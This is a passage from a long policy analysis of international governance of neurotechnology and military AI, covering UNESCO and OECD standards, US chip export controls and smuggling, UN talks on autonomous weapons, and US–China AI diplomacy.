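Negotiators seem to have removed the weapons clause. The Sociable's long excerpts from the corresponding part of the May 2025 draft include provisions against non-consensual interrogation, social control and torture, but don't mention weapons. The three commissions' brochure on the adopted text mentions "peaceful use" but not weapons, and Inside Privacy's summary mentions neither. All three accounts are selective, so they don't prove that the clause is gone.

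The rewrite was justified because the draft clause arguably covered the Tasers that many police forces carry. The draft defined the nervous system to include the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord.

The provision on surveillance became weaker too. The 2024 draft opposed any surveillance of mental states, but the adopted text opposes it only when it is arbitrary or unlawful. A government can make surveillance lawful by passing a law, and then argue that following the law isn't arbitrary.

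UNIDIR's finding that governance efforts had not considered military applications is slightly too strong, because UNESCO's experts did consider them, but it fairly describes the outcome. Some general provisions could still protect soldiers. Inside Privacy reports that the Recommendation calls on states to prohibit direct or indirect pressure on people to use neurotechnology for enhancement, which would seem to rule out ordering a pilot to accept brain stimulation. If an air force counts as an employer, the rule on working hours would also pose a problem for the Neurable project, which includes EEG headphones for off-duty hours. An air force could easily argue that neither provision applies to it.

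The one relevant binding duty on armed forces comes from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires its member states to check whether any new weapon or method of warfare would be illegal. UNIDIR concludes that this covers BCIs that play a role in attacks. However, each state reviews its own weapons, and the United States never ratified the protocol, though it conducts such reviews as a matter of policy.

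### The OECD, the Human Rights Council and Chile

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that includes neither China nor Russia, adopted the first international standard on neurotechnology in December 2019. Its Recommendation on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology emphasises stewardship, safety, privacy, trust and public deliberation, according to *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of brain-computer interfaces for speech. It also encourages governments and companies to anticipate misuse.

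The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states, has concentrated on existing law. In April 2025, its resolution 58/6 ordered guidelines on applying human rights to neurotechnology, from design to use. The council acknowledged in the resolution that these technologies "may lack adequate regulation", as quoted in Heilprin's *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind* (2026). The guidelines were still under development, according to UNIDIR's 2026 conference summary. In March 2026, the council also asked governments for information about the risks of using neurotechnology in the justice system and the safeguards it would need.

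Chile went further than either organisation by amending its constitution in 2021. The constitution now requires laws on the use of science and technology in people to give special protection to brain activity and information from it. Supporters call such protections "neurorights".

UNIDIR cites critics who object that terms such as "mental integrity" are too broad for courts to apply, that the change may be premature, and that it could hinder useful medical research. Some also think courts could protect people by interpreting existing rights to cover new devices. But Chile's change did produce an enforceable rule. In 2023 the country's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American headset maker, to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had championed neurorights. The ruling doesn't fully answer the critics, because an ordinary privacy law might have led to the same order.

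### Why rivals could agree

UNESCO's members could agree because the Recommendation doesn't require any of them to give up a military capability. An air force can still buy every device it was planning to. The text also avoids the trade-off between transparency and security because it doesn't require states to admit inspectors, who could learn their secrets. The voting rules also made agreement easier, since a simple majority of the General Conference can adopt a recommendation, whereas any single government can veto an agreement in the talks on biological weapons.

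*A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* (Bublitz, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt until researchers properly understand how such implants affect the mind. Compliance would be fairly easy to check, at least for products on open sale, because surgery leaves records and a company can't advertise an implant while keeping it secret. But Chinese and American companies are competing to develop implants, so a moratorium would require both countries to give something up, and each government would want to know that the other was holding its companies back. Governments can adopt the Recommendation without that assurance.

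### Can soft law lead to binding law?

One argument for soft law is that it gives governments shared definitions before they negotiate binding rules. American officials' failure to settle on a definition of BCIs for export controls shows how much time shared definitions could save. Inside Privacy adds that courts and regulators could use the Recommendation to interpret existing privacy laws, and that legislators could build on it. According to Smedley, UNESCO is already helping more than 80 countries turn its principles on the ethics of technology into national law.

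The European Union's AI Act is an example of this influence, because its definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. Inside Privacy says the Act also took some inspiration from UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on AI, but this is a weaker example because the European Commission proposed the Act seven months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. The best precedent for agreement between military rivals may be the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The UN General Assembly called on states in 1963 not to put them there, and the Outer Space Treaty made that a legal duty four years later. But the United States and the Soviet Union had both already said they had no plans to do so.

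The argument against soft law is that governments face very little penalty for breaking it. In the repeated game described earlier, a government that cheats unpunished gets 5 in every period instead of 3, so cheating is the better choice however much it values the future. Public criticism could change this only if it lowered the payoff from cheating by more than 2, and it may have little effect on a government that controls its own press.

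States can also leave UNESCO with few consequences. In July 2025, four months before the vote in Samarkand, the United States announced that it would withdraw at the end of 2026.

Non-binding rules are therefore most useful to governments that already want to comply and need to know how. A health ministry that wants to regulate brain-sensing earbuds can copy much of the Recommendation, but the Recommendation does little to deter an interior ministry that wants to scan detainees' brains.

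### Governments that use neurotechnology on their own people

*A New X-Risk Factor* (2020), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, took this worry to an extreme, arguing that BCIs could help a totalitarian government last indefinitely. Dictators have always had to guess who was loyal. A ruler who could detect dissent before anyone acted on it, or change dissenters' brains, would be much harder to overthrow.

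Today's BCIs are a long way from this, and Horiuchi cites research suggesting that decoding depends partly on whether the person cooperates or resists. Errors would also be a serious problem. Suppose that 1,000 of a country's 100,000 officials are disloyal, and that a scanner judges each person correctly 90% of the time. It would flag 900 disloyal officials and 9,900 loyal ones, so 11 of every 12 people flagged would be loyal.

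Governments can also make such guesses more cheaply, without a headset. In one study Horiuchi describes, AI models estimated people's personalities from their old Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with people's own questionnaire answers, which means they accounted for only about 8% of the variation and are a poor basis for any decision about an individual.

Even an inaccurate scanner can do harm, because people can lose their jobs or their freedom if officials believe a bad reading. A repressive government might even tolerate false alarms, since people who think a scanner works may censor themselves. These dangers are much closer than mind-reading and don't depend on better technology.

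Rival states have little reason to enforce restraint when a government scans its own citizens, because the scanning does not make them less safe, and scanning their own citizens in return would hurt only those citizens. By contrast, a country that deploys a forbidden weapon makes its rival less safe, and the rival can respond by building the same weapon. Foreign governments can impose sanctions or refuse to sell scanning equipment, but they bear the cost while most of the benefit goes to people abroad. Export controls do little when the repressive government can buy from its own companies.

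Binding human rights law has the same weakness. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of thought even in an emergency, but China signed it in 1998 and has never ratified it. Enforcement depends mostly on domestic courts, as in Chile, and these are unlikely to constrain a government that controls them.

States have more reason to protect their people's neural data from foreigners. UNIDIR suggests treating it as a strategic asset, because it can reveal how much stress individuals can stand and how easily others could influence them. Governments could restrict its transfer abroad and look closely at any military data on foreign-owned platforms. These measures serve a state's own interests and need no agreement with a rival, but they would not protect people from their own government.

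### UNIDIR's proposals for disarmament forums

Disarmament diplomats have said little about neurotechnology. Mantellassi and Madziwa mention that it came up briefly in a UN Security Council briefing that Switzerland organised in October 2024, and that neuroscience has received some attention under the biological and chemical weapons treaties, including in the 2021 decision on aerosolised drugs.

UNIDIR proposes an audit of how well existing disarmament agreements could deal with neurotechnology. This would be cheap and would commit nobody to a new treaty. Besides confirming that brain stimulators fall outside the biological and chemical weapons bans, the audit might find problems that rivals share an interest in solving. For example, a soldier who surrenders with an implant might still be able to call in an air strike, and captors who feared this might treat every such soldier as a threat.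 UNIDIR therefore sees a need for implants that the operator can switch off and for a reliable third party to verify that they are off, which would benefit every army whose soldiers might be captured.

The institute also suggests extending the Human Rights Council's guidelines to armed forces, or writing a similar set for them. Either would fill the most obvious gap in the UNESCO text but would be just as hard to enforce.

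UNIDIR's other main proposal is for states to report voluntarily on neurotechnology research with potential military significance. Such reports are a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers suspicion without limiting capabilities. They could help if governments are exaggerating one another's progress, which is easy to do when people describe the technology with phrases like "brain-control weaponry". But many states neglect the similar reports under the Biological Weapons Convention, and a state with a secret programme can leave it out. The United States already publishes contracts such as Neurable's, so reporting would reveal less new information about its work than about a more secretive state's. A few armed forces could start modestly by reporting their fatigue-monitoring trials, which are not very secret and which others could partly check against published research.

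## United States controls on AI chips for China

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to hold back China's AI development by denying the country the best chips. As with the controls on neurotechnology buyers, China never agreed to any limit and American developers accept none. Without China's agreement, the United States has to find and close each new way around the controls, so it has changed the rules repeatedly.

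### Why chips are easier to control than software

A trained AI model is a file that can be sent over the internet. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a gigabit connection can transfer in under three hours. But chips have to be shipped physically, and they come from a few suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of those. TSMC prints the chips' finest patterns with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can build. Most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the chips comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung.

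US export rules apply along this chain because they can cover goods made abroad with American technology. In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security fined the German company Bosch about $36 million on this basis. According to Miller & Chevalier, Bosch had supplied German-made sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei.

The bureau decides whether to control a chip mainly by its speed, which a laboratory can measure without knowing how the buyer plans to use it. The bureau therefore mostly avoids having to tell military chips from civilian ones.

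### The limits and the chips designed to fit them

The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, does about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Rule | Numeric limit |
|---|---|
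| October 2022 | Licence needed at 4,800 TPP or more, if the chip can also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more |
| October 2023 | Licence needed at 4,800 TPP, or at 1,600 if the chip packs at least 5.92 TPP into each square millimetre; lighter controls on some weaker chips |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for Nvidia's H20 and chips with similar memory or connection speeds |
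| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP with memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for chips in data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total |

Nvidia responded to the first rule with the A800, which had the same processing power as an earlier chip but slower connections of 400 GB/s. The 2023 revision therefore dropped the connection-speed test. It kept the licensing requirement for all of China and was meant to close loopholes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023).

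Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of about 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the lighter controls began for a chip of its density. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and memory speed matters a great deal when a model is answering users. The H20 was therefore good for running models, though poor for training them. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence to export it to China, then agreed that summer to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue from those sales. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying it.

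In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips freely, most other countries needed licences that officials would usually grant, and countries such as China would usually be refused. The rule was also meant to stop Chinese companies from using chips in data centres abroad. American companies and several friendly governments objected, and in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply in full, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule.

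The bureau took another 18 months to replace it. During that time, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI companies, according to the Reuters report *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026).

### The January 2026 opening

In January 2026 the United States relaxed its policy on direct sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same total processing performance as the H100 but faster memory. Its processing performance is nearly seven times that of the H20, which the government had restricted nine months earlier.

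An exporter can ship a chip to China only if the chip is already on sale in the United States and the exports don't delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. Shipments to China can't exceed half of what the exporter has shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list any remote users in China, Russia and six other places.

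The laboratory test is a good check on what leaves the United States, since it would catch a faster chip with a false label, but it can't detect what happens afterwards. An army contractor could rent the chips from a Chinese cloud company under another name, and the first safeguard against this is the cloud company's own screening.

According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), President Trump had said he would allow H200 sales in return for 25% of the revenue, and the White House announced a 25% tariff on chips of this class the day before the rule took effect. Requiring payment weakens the claim that the controls are purely about security, because a payment doesn't make a chip any less useful to a rival's armed forces.

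Few sales followed at first. Shipments stalled while Beijing promoted Chinese alternatives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

### Chinese companies with data centres abroad

A Chinese company can use AI chips without bringing them into China, by buying them for a subsidiary in Singapore or renting time on chips that someone else owns in Malaysia.

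The bureau has required licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world since November 2023. After it stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, some exporters apparently assumed that this requirement had lapsed too. The bureau issued guidance on 31 May 2026 confirming that it still applied, according to Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*. Exporters have to find out where a customer's ultimate parent company is based. Genuine data centre operators could keep using the chips they already had.

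Renting chips remotely was still largely uncontrolled, because the bureau had long held that remote access to a computer was not in itself an export. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that changed this approach and took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance). Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

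The limit equals about 760 H200s, which is low for training. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 calculations, roughly the scale of the largest training runs of 2025. The limit may restrict the use of finished models less, since a company could rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators and split its users among them.

Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American companies' data centres in those countries are exempt, but exporters must report shipments to them.

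AsiaOne reports that the rule also exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies. This makes the rule harder to enforce, because the chips that recommend videos can often train a language model too. For these customers, the bureau again has to know what a chip will be used for, which its performance limits were supposed to make unnecessary.

### Smuggling and the penalties for it

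Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute. Indictments and investigative journalism account for nearly 300,000. The rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling, so the lower end of the range is much better supported than the upper. An earlier working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, announced in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

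BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* summarises two large cases that American prosecutors brought in March 2026. In the first, the FBI arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two colleagues. Prosecutors allege that they diverted servers to China through Taiwan and South-East Asia in a scheme worth $2.5 billion, using false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. Auditors who count servers without switching them on may miss such dummies. The second case concerns an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million, or some $227,000 each. Their small size and high value make servers attractive to smuggle.

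Companies have also paid large penalties. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million for unlicensed shipments through South Korea. According to Miller & Chevalier, this was the legal maximum, twice the value of the transactions. Even a penalty that large may not deter a seller who thinks detection is unlikely. If a sale brings a 40% profit and the fine is twice the sale price, breaking the rule is profitable on average when the chance of being caught is below 20%. The threat of prison should deter individuals more.

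Enforcement also depends on politics. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is under investigation over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China, but says it complies with all applicable laws. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist but that the Commerce Department had not done so. Trump suggested that the department may have wanted to avoid a "blow up" with China.

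### The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan

If China could make enough good chips, American controls would lose most of their force. Whether it can depends heavily on other governments.

The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some older ones. Japan, home of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, restricted 23 types of chipmaking equipment that year. Some of these controls are looser than the American ones, and the US Senate is considering a bill to compel both countries to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Dutch and Japanese companies would lose sales in one of their largest markets, while much of the benefit would go to the American effort to stay ahead. Compelling them might work quickly, but it could lead those companies to stop using American parts, as satellite makers did.

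Taiwan's part is to stop TSMC from making chips for restricted Chinese customers. In 2024 investigators found TSMC-made components in Huawei's AI processors, apparently ordered through another company. American rules now treat certain advanced chips from unapproved designers as restricted data centre chips unless the factory shows otherwise. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways a factory can do this.

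The resulting shortage of AI chips in China is severe. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei moved up the training version of its next chip by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*).

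SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* gives a more optimistic view of Chinese capacity. It estimates that SMIC, China's main chipmaker, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. The two forecasts are compatible because a processor without fast memory is little use for AI. Together they suggest that China's output could rise quickly once it solves the memory problem, which Epoch AI expects to ease by 2030.

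### How far behind are Chinese models?

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Chinese models are much closer to American ones than that figure would suggest. In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had been about 7 months behind the best American ones on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. By December 2026 they were still some months behind. Comparisons of public models probably understate the gap, because the leading American developers have stronger models they haven't released.

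If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would take about two years to match what the leader can do today. Chinese developers have caught up faster than this. They can learn from published research and train on the answers of American models, and one company can concentrate its chips on a single training run even when the country is short of them. A chip shortage may therefore limit how many people and agencies in China can use advanced AI more than it delays the first Chinese model of a given ability.

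Chip controls also can't take back a model once someone has published it. The exemption for published research that limits controls on BCI decoders generally covers published models too, and requiring a licence would achieve little when anyone can download the file. The diffusion rule controlled the weights, or trained parameters, of certain models, but only if their developers kept them private. The bureau never enforced this control, and the November 2026 rule deleted the category. A ban on publishing American weights would not affect the strongest open-weight models, which are Chinese.

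After a dangerous model has been published, chip controls can still slow an army that wants to run millions of copies at once, because that would take a great many chips. They offer almost no protection against a terrorist group, which might need only one copy and a few servers to run it.

### China's countermeasures

China dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its controls on memory chips and chipmaking tools, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, cars and electronics. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) describes the licence requirement as retaliation for American chip controls, although new US tariffs were the immediate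 trigger. The resulting shortages threatened to stop factories in the United States and Europe.

That October, China announced much wider rare-earth controls less than two weeks after the United States published the Affiliates Rule, which covers subsidiaries of companies on its Entity List. Each side suspended its new measure under a truce the following month. The United States also lowered tariffs, and China agreed to buy soybeans and act against fentanyl ingredients.

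The truce has been extended until 10 January 2027. When the United States restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026, China's commerce ministry accused it of abusing export controls and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen two days later but left the chip dispute unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

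On 24 November Beijing extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The extension lasts two months, whereas the previous suspension lasted a year. It ends three weeks before foreign data centres must have their American licences, so Beijing can threaten to restore the ban while Washington is deciding how strictly to apply the new rule. A separate ban on dual-use exports to the US military remained in force throughout, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

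### Do the controls help or hinder an agreement?

Supporters of the controls argue that they buy time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. It also claims that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, which allows for Huawei to be at several per cent of Nvidia's output already, but both sources find a very large gap.

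Any time the controls gain is valuable only if someone uses it. A secure lead could let American developers spend longer on safety, as some of the race models described earlier predict, or let diplomats negotiate before China catches up, but the controls don't require either. An American company seven months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of its nearest American competitor, which can buy all the chips it can afford.

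The United States can also trade its controls for concessions. The 2025 truce is good evidence that both governments will suspend export restrictions in such a deal. However, the terms Ganglani lists concern trade, drugs and minerals, and none limits what either country does with AI. If the United States gives up its controls in exchange for soybean purchases, it can't offer them again in exchange for a limit on training runs.

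Critics reply that the controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry, which they are meant to slow. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, with orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Those companies would probably have bought more from Nvidia if they had been free to. But some of the growth came after Washington offered to license Nvidia's H200, when Beijing was steering buyers towards Chinese chips. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and selling it American chips now would probably not change that.

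A stronger objection may be that the controls make a future agreement harder to reach and verify. While China depends on foreign suppliers, the records of a few companies reveal a good deal about how much compute it has. A separate Chinese supply chain would remove that evidence. Smuggling has already created a stock of chips that their owners have strong reasons not to declare, which would make it harder to count chips under a treaty. China also has grounds to suspect that any American proposal to limit compute is another attempt to keep it behind. The United States could test that suspicion by offering to relax some controls in exchange for a limit that also applied to American developers.

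## Talks on military AI and the US–China incident channel

Unlike chip controls, limits on how a rival's army uses AI require the rival's agreement. Members of a UN weapons treaty have been meeting in Geneva to discuss rules for weapons that pick their own targets. The United States and China also talk directly, mostly about keeping an AI accident from turning into a conflict. By early December 2026, neither set of talks had produced a binding limit on any weapon.

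### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapons system identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. A drone sent to search ten square kilometres and attack any tank it recognises is autonomous in this sense, but one that an operator steers into a tank is not. Armies want such weapons partly because, once an enemy jams the radio link, only a drone that can finish the attack by itself is still useful. Both sides in Ukraine have used drones that guide themselves over the final stretch.

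The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with a separate protocol for each type of weapon. Members began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't predict. The proposal would allow other autonomous weapons but limit, for example, where and for how long they may search.

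The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a new protocol. The United States prefers voluntary standards, and Russia argues that the existing laws of war are enough. China's position is harder to classify because in 2018 it proposed a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Its definition excluded any weapon that someone could switch off after launch, so the ban would cover only weapons that few military commanders would want.

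The CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the two countries used theirs to wear down the majority at the review conference in November 2026. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to define. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the majority was asking only for a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 both phrases were gone, and the members agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028.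 They will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

The expert group's job has moved from formulating elements of an instrument to drafting a whole one, and either Russia or the United States can still block the result. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, was generous in defending this as a "significant step forward".

The CCW has sometimes made rules despite needing consensus. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China later joined the ban. But many armies now think they need autonomous drones, and few thought that about blinding lasers.

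Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty on autonomous weapons will have to pursue it outside the CCW. When the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel landmines, a group of governments wrote their own treaty, which opened for signature in Ottawa in 1997 and now has more than 150 members. It has greatly reduced the trade in mines and their use, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 five of Russia's European neighbours decided to leave because they wanted mines for their own defence. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could also lose members if they felt threatened by a non-member.

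Compliance would also be harder to check than it is for mines. A drone that waits for an operator's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could quickly remove the approval step. Wreckage might show what the software was able to do, but not necessarily whether somebody had approved the strike. An inspector would need the drone's code and logs, which an army at war would not hand over.

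### Voluntary declarations on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits in 2023 called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Participants discuss principles with companies and researchers, and each government then chooses whether to endorse a statement; they don't negotiate a treaty. At the first summit, in The Hague, the United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Endorsing states say they will review new systems for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

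| Statement | States endorsing it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | 58 by the end of 2024 | Yes | No |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| REAIM principles, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

Within three years, both leading AI powers have stopped endorsing the summits' statements. The first statement was so general that endorsing it required nothing of them, and China withdrew its support when the second summit produced a more specific one. The American refusal in 2026 fits the Trump administration's wider dislike of international rules on AI. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said in A Coruña that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma.

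These declarations can still be useful among allies. A small country buying its first AI targeting system can copy their testing rules, and allies who fight together need to trust one another's equipment. The declarations do little to ease rivalry, since the states most worried about each other have not endorsed the same text since 2023.

### When a soldier's brain is part of the weapon

Nearly every proposal for military AI relies on some notion of human control. The Red Cross wants this control to be "meaningful", and the Pentagon asked for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in a 2023 directive. Brain–computer interfaces make both standards harder to apply, because the standards depend on being able to tell when a human has made a decision.

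Unlike pulling a trigger, producing a brain signal may not be deliberate. About a third of a second after someone notices something important, the brain produces a characteristic electrical response. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used this response in a threat-detection system it described in 2012. Software flagged possible threats in video from a wide-angle camera, and a person wearing an EEG cap looked at the flagged images. The software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour. Adding the person's brain responses reduced that to five.

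That is a good way to find things worth looking at, but noticing a vehicle isn't the same as deciding to destroy it. The laws of war require an attacker to judge whether a target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, which takes longer than a third of a second. If an army connected such a system directly to a missile, a soldier could approve an attack just by noticing a target.

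Active BCIs, which the user deliberately controls, avoid this problem but have others. NeuroDoctrine claims 98% accuracy for its drone headband, which would still mean one wrong command in 50. The startup also says one operator could direct 500 machines. If each machine needed one decision about an attack every ten minutes, the operator would have to make 50 decisions a minute, or one every 1.2 seconds. A human would technically be involved in every attack, but the software would make most of the real choices.

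The machine can also influence the soldier. Software already determines which targets an operator sees and in what order. A BCI that sends signals to the brain could add a sensation that draws attention to one of them, and stimulation might make the operator more alert or less hesitant. The records would show that a human approved the strike, but investigators would struggle to tell how much the machine had influenced that approval. Much of this is still speculative for BCIs, but the problem already exists with ordinary screens because people tend to accept a computer's suggestion when they are tired or rushed.

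In the UNIDIR example, a captured soldier can still call in an air strike through an implant. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacking someone who has surrendered, provided that the person commits no hostile act. Unlike a rifle, commands sent through an implant are invisible to captors, so somebody has to verify that the implant is off.

Today's implants send signals only a short distance, so captors could start by removing any external transmitter and holding the prisoner in a room that blocks radio waves. They could also measure radio emissions, although a silent implant might transmit later. Reading the device's software would be a more thorough check, but the prisoner's own army would regard it as espionage. Switching the implant off could be cruel if it controls an artificial limb or suppresses seizures. The Red Cross already visits prisoners of war and would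 be a natural neutral inspector, but it would need technical help from the manufacturers. Armies could also build implants with a separate switch for military functions, which an inspector could check without seeing the rest of the design.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had jointly stated a limit on military AI.

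Nobody can verify compliance with the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons, because the relevant software runs on some of the most secret networks in the United States and China. The commitment may hold anyway, because a leader who lets a machine launch nuclear weapons gives up the government's most important decision. That gives each side a reason to comply whatever the other does. The main reason to cheat would be fear of a surprise attack that killed the leadership before it could order a response. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter for that case, and Russia is not a party to the Lima statement.

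The Lima statement is also narrow. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which still allows AI to be used to sort satellite images or judge whether a radar signal is a missile. The first draft of the US political declaration, in February 2023, would have kept humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, but Washington dropped that clause before the final version. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A president who has ten minutes to act and receives only a computer's high-confidence conclusion would still make the decision, but without control over the evidence behind it.

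Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and urges the two governments to look for red lines that both could accept. His approach seems sensible, because AI could reduce false alarms as well as cause them. One such line might require an early-warning centre to confirm any AI alert with a second kind of sensor and a human analyst. This would be no easier to verify than a complete ban, but it would address false alarms, which are the most likely way for an accidental nuclear war to begin.

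### An AI dialogue with two names

The United States and China began official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. American officials called the talks "candid and constructive", while the Chinese side called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that the two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years.

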